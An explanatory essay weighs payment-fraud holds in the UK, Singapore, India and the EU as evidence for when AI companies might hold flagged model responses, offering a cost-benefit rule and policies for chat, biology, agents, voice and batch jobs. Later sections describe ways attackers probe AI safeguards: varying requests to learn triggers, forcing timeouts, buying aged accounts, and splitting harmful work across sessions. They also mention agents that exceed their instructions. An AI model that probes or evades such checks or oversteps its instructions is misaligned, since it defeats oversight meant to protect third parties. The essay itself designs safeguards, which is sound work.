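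The cooling-off periods start earlier, when someone prepares to move money. DBS made customers wait 12 hours after adding a recipient, raising a transfer limit or changing their phone number or email address from March 7, 2026, according to *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees* (2026). Banks have introduced such periods gradually, according to *Stepping up of surveillance and enforcement actions against online investment scams* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. A customer who pays the same landlord every month would hardly notice them.

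#### India

The Reserve Bank of India's April 2026 proposal was much broader. The payer's bank would have debited the account provisionally, waited an hour and then sent the money, unless the payer canceled. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and checks were exempt. The delay would have applied only to transfers above ₹10,000, a little over $100. These made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the threshold would have excluded only 1.5% of the losses. The paper doesn't give the share of honest transfers above that amount, which would have affected how often customers noticed the delay.

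By November, the central bank had dropped the mandatory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Under the new draft, customers could choose a trusted person whose approval would be needed for transfers above a limit the customer sets. The trusted person would have an hour to approve each transfer. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) adds that customers would also get a switch that immediately blocks most outgoing payments. The draft rules would start on July 1, 2027.

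#### The EU

By contrast, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires an instant transfer in euros to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time to call the customer. A bank that has doubts about a payment generally has to reject it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the name on the account, and tell the customer the result before the customer approves a transfer. The customer can go ahead even if the names don't match.

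A name check is good at catching a mistyped account number or a mule posing as a well-known company, but it is much less effective when a criminal gives the victim the mule's real name and a plausible story.

### What happened to losses in the UK

The UK's evaluation is the most careful among these countries, but it covers reimbursement rather than payment holds. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to repay a customer who was badly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable.

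Frontier Economics compared scams from April to December 2023 with those in the first year of the policy. After adjusting for a regular summer peak, it found that the monthly value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The table shows some of its other results, and the last two rows compare 2023 with 2025.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
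| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Annual losses on international transfers | £21 million | £60 million |
| Annual scam payments to crypto exchanges | about £59 million | about £153 million |

The estimated 21% fall and the monthly number of scam payments are based on the date of payment and include only scams that victims reported within a few months. The losses on international transfers come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts claims by the date the bank closed them. UK Finance also reports that scam claims rose in 2025. Frontier Economics attributes the difference between that rise and its own estimated fall to investment scams, which victims may take an average of 18 months to report. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that nobody yet knows whether investment scams have fallen.

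The £73 million can't be attributed to holds, because the power to delay payments arrived 23 days after mandatory reimbursement, too soon to separate their effects. Banks also improved their fraud models, wrote sharper warnings and screened incoming payments for money mules. One firm told Frontier Economics that after it introduced a way to hold and release riskier payments, its losses were about half what it had forecast. But the same program added machine-learning models, warning screens, clearer name checks and customer education, so the firm's experience provides little evidence about the effect of holds.

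Name checks are easier to discount as an explanation for the later fall. The largest UK banks had offered them since 2020, covering about 90% of transactions, so most of the checks' effect probably came before 2023. Smaller firms added them in October 2023 and October 2024, which may explain some of the fall.

The evidence for reimbursement is better. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The firms with the most to lose from the new liability improved the most. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. Firms tend to have a more ordinary year after an unusually bad one, and some were catching up on controls that others already had, though a fall as large as 94% is hard to attribute to luck.

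The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* describes the fall as "due to the policy". The regulator's consultants, Frontier Economics, concluded only that reimbursement at least partly drove the fall. Their study had no comparison group because the rules covered every firm at once.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks reimbursed victims for 88% of the money lost in claims covered by the policy over its first 18 months, or £316 million. Reimbursement alone only moves losses from customers to banks. It reduces fraud by giving banks a reason to stop more payments, for example by holding them.

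### What happened to losses in Singapore

Scam victims in Singapore lost S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, down 17.9% from S$500.2 million a year earlier. The median loss fell by about a fifth, to S$1,350. The earlier period ended before the draining rule began, so the timing is at least consistent with the rule having reduced losses.

The 17.9% fall in losses will probably shrink. In October 2025, the Association of Banks in Singapore cited police figures showing a 12.6% fall for the first half of that year. The police now put that fall at 4.3%, apparently because more losses came to light. If the police revise the 2026 total up by the same proportion, to about S$450 million, the fall will be closer to 10%.

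Holds are again only one of several possible causes. The draining rule applies only to balances of S$50,000 or more, so it can't directly explain a fall in the median loss, which is far below the smallest amount that could trigger the rule. Police and banks were also sending warnings. AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) reports that a two-month operation sent more than 27,000 text messages to over 15,000 customers and prevented an estimated S$35 million in losses. If that estimate is right, the warnings prevented substantial losses without any day-long holds on payments.

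The banks could measure the hold's effect much more clearly from their own records. An account with S$51,000 falls under the draining rule and one with S$49,000 doesn't, but their owners are otherwise much alike. If scams took less from accounts just above the threshold than from those just below it, but only after October 2025, the hold would be the likely reason.

### How many honest payments wait

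The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a "substantial number of flagged transactions are ultimately legitimate". It does not give the share of payments that banks hold or the share of held payments that turn out to be scams, the two figures that would be most useful for judging holds.

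In the UK, scams took £116 of every £1 million sent. Suppose a bank holds £1,000 of every £1 million and catches 70% of the fraud, which would be very good. The held money would then include about £81 of fraud and £919 of legitimate payments, so about 8% of it would be fraudulent.

Singapore's text messages suggest a similar proportion. If all of the roughly 900 disrupted scams involved customers who got a message, about 6% of the customers who got one were being scammed. The true share could be higher, because some of the others may have been victims who ignored the message.

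Holding suspicious payments can be justified even if only 8% are scams, provided the payments are large. If a bank holds a S$30,000 transfer with an 8% chance of being a scam, and one victim in six cancels, the hold saves an average of S$400. India's proposal did not limit delays to suspicious transfers. At the UK's fraud rate, and with the same share of victims cancelling, holding an ordinary ₹10,000 transfer would save about a fifth of a rupee. India's fraud rate may be different, and its proposed one-hour delay was much shorter than a day-long hold, but a blanket delay was still harder to defend than one triggered by suspicion.

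Frontier Economics found that the stronger UK controls had made some payments more difficult, mostly transfers to crypto exchanges, payments abroad, and payments by customers who seemed vulnerable or might be money mules. Use of Faster Payments kept growing each year. Complaints to the UK's financial ombudsman were equivalent to about 1% to 2% of scam claims at most firms and 4% to 13% at four others. But the complaints were about reimbursement decisions, so they don't measure how customers feel about waiting.

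### Victims who insist on paying

A hold does not protect a victim who remains under the criminal's influence until it ends. The Reserve Bank of India listed this among the weaknesses of its own plan. The plan would have let customers exempt an urgent payment or a particular payee from the delay, and a criminal could persuade a victim to use the exemption as easily as to make the payment.

Singapore doesn't let customers approve a recipient in advance to avoid the draining rule. But the bank releases a held payment automatically, so the money still goes through if the victim keeps believing the scammer's story. The hold works best against scams that depend on panic, such as a frightening call from a fake bank official, because the victim may reconsider after a night's sleep or a conversation with a relative. It probably won't change the mind of someone who has spent six months getting to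 know a fake investment adviser. Investment scams cost people in Singapore S$170 million in the first half of 2026, about 41% of all scam losses.

UK banks have more reason to argue with the customer, because they will probably have to repay the money. They rejected only about 3% of claims, by value, because the customer hadn't been careful enough. Several banks told Frontier Economics that they rely on specialist teams who call the customer and try to change their mind, which the banks call "breaking the spell". The UK's extra days are meant for this kind of conversation.

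Two other designs depend less on the victim's judgment. In Brazil, the recipient's bank can freeze the money even if the sender still believes the payment is legitimate. In India's proposal, a trusted person who hasn't been talking to the criminal gives a second opinion, though that person may be unavailable when a payment is urgent. The Reserve Bank of India originally wanted to make this compulsory for transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, but the new draft makes it voluntary. This respects customers' independence, but the people who most need a second opinion may not sign up.

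### Fraud that moves elsewhere

A criminal who knows about the draining rule can avoid triggering it by splitting the money into several payments. Suppose a victim in Singapore has S$100,000 in an account. The criminal can ask for S$50,000 on Monday, which is exactly half, and S$25,000 on Wednesday, which is half of what is left. The remaining S$25,000 is below the rule's minimum balance, so the victim can send all of it on Friday. The bank's other checks may still catch this, and the criminal has to keep the victim convinced for most of a week.

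In the UK, the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams. Frontier Economics found some evidence that criminals were asking victims for several smaller payments instead of one large one.

The larger worry is that fraud may have moved to international transfers, which UK reimbursement doesn't cover. Annual losses on those transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, after several stable years. If all of that had moved from domestic transfers, the overall fall in fraud would be roughly £34 million a year instead of £73 million, though the two sets of figures date scams differently. Frontier Economics estimates that the policies cost banks and other payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year, which would then exceed the benefits.

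That is the most pessimistic interpretation. If scams that victims report late have fallen as much as the others, the original fall was £91 million, and the net figure would be about £52 million. Domestic fraud might also have grown without the policy. Payments to crypto exchanges, another exempt category, rose even more, but most of them are already in the domestic totals, and they had been rising since before the policy. The policy still looks likely to benefit consumers, though by a smaller margin over its costs than the headline figure suggests. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

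Losses in Singapore to business email fraud, in which criminals pose as suppliers or executives, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to police figures cited by scam.sg. The draining rule covers only personal accounts, and the timing suggests that criminals may have moved to business accounts to avoid the holds. But deceiving an accounts department takes different skills from frightening a pensioner, so the rise may be unrelated.

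### Urgent payments

The Association of Banks in Singapore told customers to plan ahead for payments with a deadline, such as share purchases, because a delay could cost them fees. Customers who can't wait can ask the bank to verify and release the payment at a branch, at an ATM or by phone, depending on the bank. A phone call is convenient, but a victim coached by a scammer can make one too. Visiting a branch takes longer, but it lets staff question the customer in person.

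Readers soon complained in *The Straits Times*. One wrote that banks shouldn't hold up genuine transfers, and another asked them to exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025) replied in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* that a bank can't confirm who owns an account at another bank, and that some scammers move money between a victim's own accounts before taking it.

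The second reason is a good one. The first is a lack of information, which banks could fix by sharing the account holder's name, as European banks do. They could then release many legitimate transfers sooner, although they would still have to watch what happened to the money next. Fintech News Singapore reports that Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, also asked about transfers to government agencies, and that the Monetary Authority was reviewing the safeguards.

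Holding a S$30,000 transfer for a day is mild compared with disabling the customer's whole account, which may leave them unable to buy groceries. In September 2026, Singapore's parliament gave the police power to order banks and telephone companies to disable accounts linked to scams. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members worried about innocent people losing access to their money.

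## Which AI requests to hold, judged by the payments evidence

An AI response is more like an instant payment than a card purchase, because the company can't get it back after sending it. But a bank customer can lose all their savings in one transfer, while an attacker who needs 200 responses gains very little from the first. A company deciding whether to hold a response has to judge whether being unable to get it back matters more than how little that one response might help an attacker.

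### How far the comparison goes

| Question | Card purchase | Instant payment | AI response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Usually, with a refund | Seldom; sending banks in the UK recovered 16% of the value | No |
| Can later action interrupt it? | Often, by canceling the card or stopping the parcel | Only until the thief moves the money on | Yes for a long project, hardly at all for a short one |
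| Do outcomes supply labels? | Yes, from disputes | Yes, from victims' reports, though some arrive very late | Seldom |
| Who bears the loss? | Banks, merchants and customers | Customers, or banks where the law makes them pay | Mostly people outside the transaction |
| Does the company know the user? | Yes | Yes, though mules hide the real recipient | Often only through an account and a payment method |
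| Can the offender go elsewhere? | Yes, to other cards and shops | Yes, to kinds of transfer with weaker rules | Yes, to other companies' models or open-weight ones |

The case for long holds is also weaker for AI requests than for payments. In an authorized push payment scam, the victim makes the payment, and a hold gives them time to reconsider. Someone who wants help breaking into a network won't reconsider because the response is a day late. The AI company benefits only from what it learns during the hold, so a cooling-off period would mostly be wasted.

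The exception is a stolen access key or a hijacked agent, where the account's owner is a victim too. The company can then stop the suspicious activity and ask the owner about it, as a bank does.

AI companies also get nearly the opposite feedback from that of card issuers, which hear about the fraud they miss but seldom about the honest customers they turn away. AI companies hear from honest customers whose responses were blocked, but not from the hackers they helped. OpenAI, for example, invites users to give a blocked response a thumbs-down or write to support. An AI company that adjusts its checks in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them too loose, unless it also samples traffic that no check flagged.

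Banks and AI companies also face different incentives. When UK rules made banks repay scam victims, the firms with the worst records improved most. An AI company loses customers if it holds too many responses, but if it releases a dangerous one, someone else, such as a hospital whose network goes down, bears most of the damage. Bad publicity and government pressure encourage caution, and Anthropic's unusually cautious launch of Fable suggests that their effect can be strong. Still, a company should consider the harm to everyone, not just itself, when it decides what to hold.

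*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, compares AI monitoring with the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks record customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Conversations with an AI model can reveal intimate thoughts, so they may need stronger protection than bank records. The Act is a precedent for keeping records, which helps with later review, but not for making anyone wait.

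A banned user can also move to another company's model, as de Mello Barreto points out, much as UK fraud may have moved to international transfers. If the user gets the same help elsewhere within an hour, the hold has prevented almost nothing. The benefit of a hold therefore depends on how much extra harm this particular model makes possible, which could be large for the most capable models and is close to zero for anything an open-weight model does equally well.

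The payments evidence can't show how much harm a hold prevents, which is what an AI company would most like to know. Losses fell in both the UK and Singapore after banks gained new ways to hold payments, but too much else changed at the same time to attribute the fall to the holds. The comparison is more useful for identifying what to consider when deciding which AI requests to hold.

### A rule for deciding

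A company should hold a flagged response, instead of sending it at once, when

p · Δ · (1 − r) · H > w + f · B + k

The left side is the harm the hold is likely to prevent. p is the chance that a flagged request is harmful, and Δ is the added chance of catching it if the company takes longer. H is the harm the response would do if nobody intervened, and r is the share of that harm that later action, such as a ban, would prevent anyway. The right side is the sum of the burden of the wait on the user (w), the chance that the deeper check wrongly blocks a harmless user (f) multiplied by the harm of a wrongful block (B), and the cost of running the review (k).

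Some of the inputs can come from the earlier service with 10 million requests a day. About one in 1,050 of the requests that its quick check flagged was harmful, so p is 0.00095. Its deeper check caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless ones, so Δ is 0.9 and f is 0.02. Suppose that later action would prevent half the harm, and that the user waits ten seconds and values their time at $30 an hour, so the wait costs 8.3 cents. Suppose also that a wrongful block costs $5 and the review costs one cent.

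The hold then costs about 19.3 cents. Multiplying 0.00095 by 0.9 and by 0.5 gives about 0.00043, so the hold prevents an average of about 43 cents of harm for every $1,000 of harm the response could do. It breaks even when the response could do about $450 of harm.

These inputs are illustrative, and no company has published real ones. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even harm |
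|---|---|
| None | $450 |
| The wait doubles to 20 seconds | $650 |
| The deeper check wrongly blocks 1% instead of 2% | $335 |
| The deeper check adds only a 45% chance of catching misuse | $900 |
| Harmful requests are ten times rarer among those flagged | $4,500 |
| Later action would prevent 99% of the harm | $22,600 |

The inputs p and r matter more than the length of a short wait, because either can plausibly change the answer by a factor of ten or more. They are also hard to measure, since nobody reports successful misuse. A company that wants to decide better should probably work on estimating them before it debates whether a hold should last five seconds or ten.

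H, the average harm from one response to a harmful request, is also hard to estimate. It is easy to exaggerate because most people who ask for something harmful never manage to do it. If a cyberattack would cause $10 million in damage, one would-be attacker in 1,000 succeeds because of the model, and each would-be attacker uses 100 responses, then H is $100.

When the harm is very large, the company should refuse the request instead of holding it. In the example, the deeper check misses 10% of harmful requests. Once the harm, H, passes about $101,000, the harm from those misses outweighs the $5 that an immediate refusal costs nearly every flagged user. Holding is best for harms between about $450 and $101,000. If later action would prevent 99% of the harm, the range rises to between about $22,600 and $5 million.

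Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is better than holding it, however large the harm, if the weaker model gives an attacker nothing useful and its poorer answer costs the average flagged user less than 19 cents. The added wait can also be short. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that its servers store which model took over for about an hour and usually send later requests in that conversation straight to it, so the user seldom waits for two models more than once.

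### A policy for each kind of request

The rule and the evidence on users' patience suggest something like this as a starting point:

| Request | After the quick check flags it | Longest automatic wait | If the deeper check doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Decide at once | None | Send the response |
| Dual-use biology | Use a weaker model, or hold for users who want the stronger one | 10 to 20 seconds | Use the weaker model |
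| Security work by agents | Hold actions that could do damage; review the rest in the background | 10 to 20 seconds for each such action | Don't run the action |
| Live voice | Check ahead of the speech and move risky work to text | Under two seconds | Offer a written response |
| Batch jobs | Run deeper checks before returning the result | Hours, within the deadline | Return the other results first |

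#### Ordinary chat

In ordinary chat, a general misuse filter mostly catches content that is unpleasant but not catastrophic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past conversations using the new model and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break the company's harassment rules. An insulting message can hurt someone, but it seldom does $450 of harm, so a quick decision is good enough.

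OpenAI has sometimes held a much wider range of requests than the rule would. According to the June 2026 version of its help page, if an account had recently made many risky cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI might run additional checks on every request that account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them.

There is a case for holding every request from a flagged account, because a flagged history makes harm more likely in everything the account does, and an attacker can disguise one part of a project as something dull. But holding a request for a cover letter protects nobody, because the letter can do almost no harm, however alarming the account's earlier questions were. A fast topical classifier could exempt such requests, though it would sometimes be fooled.

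#### Dual-use biology

Biology requests are hard to judge because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Reviewing a question about venom for longer won't show which purpose the user has in mind.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends heavily on r. Suppose a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage, one in 10,000 people who seek help with such an attack would succeed because of the model, and each person needs 100 responses. H is then $10,000. With the other inputs unchanged, a ten-second hold is worthwhile unless later action would prevent more than about 98% of the harm.

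If attackers need repeated help, as OpenAI expects, and bans work, r could be very high and the company could release many doubtful responses. If attackers can easily replace banned accounts, or need only ten good answers, r could be well below 98%. A company that can't tell which is true should lean toward caution, because it can't recover anything if it guesses wrong.

Anthropic avoids much of this uncertainty by not holding biology requests. In August 2026, it still rerouted dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5. A student probably still gets a good answer this way, but the arrangement doesn't suit a drug developer who needs the stronger model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Such users would probably accept a ten-second wait if it ended in a response from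 Fable, but they need verification more than a slower check.

#### Security work by agents

An agent can do damage directly, so acting later prevents much less of the harm from a single step. If r is zero, the break-even harm in the example falls to about $226, and a command that wipes a company's database does far more damage than that.

OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions is a poor substitute for holding the most dangerous actions for review. The monitor can stop a request, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that this doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

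Holding every step would make agents very slow. Suppose an agent makes 200 model calls, of which five lead to actions that could do serious damage, such as running code against a live system. Holding all 200 for ten seconds each would add 33 minutes, while holding only the five would add 50 seconds. OpenAI similarly advises developers to check each sensitive action against the scope of the job before running it, deny anything unauthorized, and pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them.

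That protects the developer's own systems, but a criminal who runs an agent will approve every action. The AI company therefore has to judge for itself what the agent is doing to other people, and a single action may not provide enough evidence. OpenAI warns that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. The deeper check on a dangerous action should include the account's recent history, which the company can summarize in advance to avoid lengthening the hold.

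#### Live voice

A ten-second silence on a call wastes the caller's time and may also make them hang up. If half of callers did, and a lost call cost as much as a wrongful block, w would be $2.50 and the break-even harm would rise to about $6,100. It's better to check the text before the system speaks it, and to answer risky requests in writing, which leaves time for a deeper check.

A company that relies on bans also has to enforce them in its voice service. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the identifier a developer attaches to each user doesn't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions. The developer has to send the same identifier with every voice session, or a user blocked in text could still use the voice service.

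#### Batch jobs

Batch customers have already agreed to wait, so w is close to zero. In the example, this lowers the break-even harm only from $450 to about $257, because wrongful blocks make up most of the remaining cost. The company benefits more from having time to run a slower check that makes fewer mistakes.

Batch processing is also the only service that lets a reviewer see many of a customer's requests together before the customer receives any results. If a batch contains hundreds of variations on one forbidden request, the reviewer can recognize the pattern. In a chat, the company would usually see that pattern only after responding to many of them.

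Nothing in the companies' public guides suggests that they use the time this way. Anthropic's *Batch processing* explains that the company processes each batch as fast as it can, finishes most within an hour, and handles each request independently. OpenAI has a fixed 24-hour window. Both companies seem to set their deadlines so that they can use spare computing capacity. When a classifier refuses a request in a batch, Anthropic returns the refusal as a "succeeded" result and doesn't describe any further review. The companies may do more than they disclose, but they appear to be missing this opportunity.

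Anthropic's customers can't collect any results from a batch until the whole batch has finished or 24 hours have passed, so holding a few requests can delay all the others. If the quick check flagged 1% of a full batch of 100,000 requests, 1,000 would need a deeper check. A company that ran 100 ten-second checks at a time would finish in less than two minutes. But if people had to review even 0.05% of the batch, they would need more than four hours to read those 50 requests, and the other 99,950 results would have to wait. The company should release those results first and deliver the rest separately.

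Wrongful blocks may also do more harm in a batch. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software can automatically retry refused requests on another Claude model, but not in batch mode, according to its manual page *Fallbacks*. The customer may discover the refusal hours later and have to send the request again. A second, more accurate check is therefore more useful for batches than for chats. Privacy is less of an obstacle than usual, because Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention for batches and so already stores the material.

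### Shortening the wait with trusted access

Online card payments to merchants the customer had already approved were much safer than payments that had only passed a quick risk check. Trusted access applies the same idea to AI users. If verification makes a flagged request 100 times less likely to be harmful, the break-even harm for a hold rises from about $450 to about $45,000, so the company can let most of a verified user's work through without a hold.

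Verifying users can greatly expand what they can do with a model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on security tasks with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue, its trusted access for defenders. The share of tasks completed rose from 2.4% to 92% for writing code that proves a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on systems the tester has permission to attack. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, many of them presumably outside a defender's work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with the extra access. These figures measure what the safeguards allow, not how long users wait, but they suggest that verification can help security professionals much more than a better hold could.

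Verification moves the wait to before a customer gets access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access, and the company aims to reply to applications within seven business days with either a decision or a request for more information. Customers who use its Mythos models through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval. Security teams have to apply before they need access, because they can't wait days for approval after discovering a break-in.

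Some users will never qualify for access programs. Individuals can apply to Anthropic only for the lowest level, Defense Access, and only if they have a paid plan. The company is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it reviews every applicant for the highest level with the US government. Anthropic was still setting up a biology access program for its Mythos models with the government and had enrolled the first participants. Short holds remain useful for people outside these programs, who would otherwise get a refusal.

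Trusted accounts are also more valuable to steal. OpenAI plans for compromised trusted identities and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require Defense Access customers to use a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect. Until then, those keys expire every seven days. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, so even the seven-day limit would probably have slowed them down.

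Customers also give up some privacy to join these programs. Anthropic generally requires them to let it store data and, by default, to let people review automated flags. Trusted access should therefore lower the chance of a hold but not end the review. A sudden change in a verified account's behavior should still lead to a hold and a call to the account's owner, as a bank would do if a customer's card was suddenly used in another country.

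Companies could treat established but unverified users as a middle group. A new account has no history, so its first risky request might get a ten-second check, while a user with a year of ordinary work might skip all but the most serious checks. Attackers would then buy old accounts, just as card thieves imitate payments that qualify for exemptions, so an account's age should reduce checks only slightly.

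### When the check runs out of time

If the deeper check hasn't finished by the deadline, the company has only the quick check's result. In the example, sending the response then does less harm on average than refusing it if H is below about $10,500. The company should therefore hold requests with H between $450 and about $10,500 briefly, but release the responses if the deeper check doesn't finish in time. If the company can instead switch users to a weaker model at a cost to them of only 50 cents, the upper threshold falls to about $1,050.

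A single default for all requests is therefore a mistake. Azure lets a request through when its filter fails, which is reasonable for copyrighted lyrics. OpenAI advises the opposite for sensitive cybersecurity actions, which is right for an agent about to run code on somebody else's network.

OpenAI follows a strict version of that advice in its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors models during training and internal testing. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The deadline limits how long the activity can continue while the teams are unsure.

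That works inside a company, where the person delayed is a colleague who can contest the decision. It would be expensive on public traffic. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, and nobody could page three teams for each of the 2,000 harmless requests that the example service blocks every day.

Letting a response through after a timeout also gives attackers a reason to cause timeouts. A company should count timeouts per account and treat an account with many timeouts like one with many flags.

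### Notice and appeal

AI companies could adopt most of the notice that UK banks must give when they delay a payment, and should add how long the wait is likely to last. The June version of OpenAI's help page quoted a message that told users the check could take extra time and offered them a faster model. Users who accepted got a response from GPT-5.6 Luna, to which OpenAI didn't apply the extra check, and the company promised not to switch anyone silently. Offering this choice is better than showing a spinner, because users can decide whether the stronger model is worth the wait.

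Companies rarely ask the user for anything during a hold, though an honest security tester could often supply proof of permission within a minute. OpenAI may prompt a flagged user to apply for trusted access, which is similar, but it doesn't help with the user's current request.

Human reviewers would do the most good by handling appeals. Five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $5, the same as a wrongful block in the example, so reviewing every blocked request would cost about as much as it saved. But the $5 cost of a wrongful block is an average. A student who can look up the answer loses almost nothing, while a professional who loses four hours at $30 an hour loses $120. If users have to ask for a review, most appeals will come from people like the professional. If a tenth of the blocked users in the example appealed, reviewers would have about 17 hours of reading a day instead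 of 174.

Attackers can appeal too, so an appeal should require something that is easy for an honest user to provide and harder for a criminal, such as a work email address or a document the company can verify. It also has to reach someone who can reverse the decision. Anthropic gives an appeal link to some organizations it has disabled for safety reasons, while OpenAI has no way to unblock an individual identifier, even after a mistake. A company shouldn't automatically impose a penalty that it can't lift.

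Warnings should generally come before bans. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI first returns an error and emails a warning, then usually waits seven days before cutting off access. That delay is fair to a developer with one bad user among thousands, but it is too long to stop an intrusion that takes three hours, so the company also needs to be able to block individual requests during the wait.

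### What a delay tells an attacker

A visible hold shows the user that something in the request looked suspicious. An attacker can learn what triggers a hold by changing the request until the wait disappears. Refusals and switches to a weaker model reveal at least as much, so this risk is a reason to design holds carefully rather than avoid them.

OpenAI's messages have become vaguer. Some older versions of its products told users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", but by June 2026 it was using a message that mentioned only additional safety checks. The newer wording gives attackers less information about what to change, but it also leaves honest users less informed. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone how long they will wait and what their options are, and to give the specific reason only to users who appeal and can verify their identity.

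A company could also delay some unflagged requests at random, so that a delay would not prove that a request had been flagged. Delaying one unflagged request for every flagged one would double the total time that users spend waiting. This is probably not worth it, since an attacker could still send the same request several times and see how often it was delayed.

Charging for failed attempts, as Anthropic does for some refusals, does more to discourage probing. It bills a few people by mistake, but each pays for only one request, while someone testing thousands of variations pays for them all.

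Repeated attempts are also evidence of misuse. If the company counts the flags on each account, it can hold the 41st version of an alarming request for longer, or it may already have cut off the account's access.
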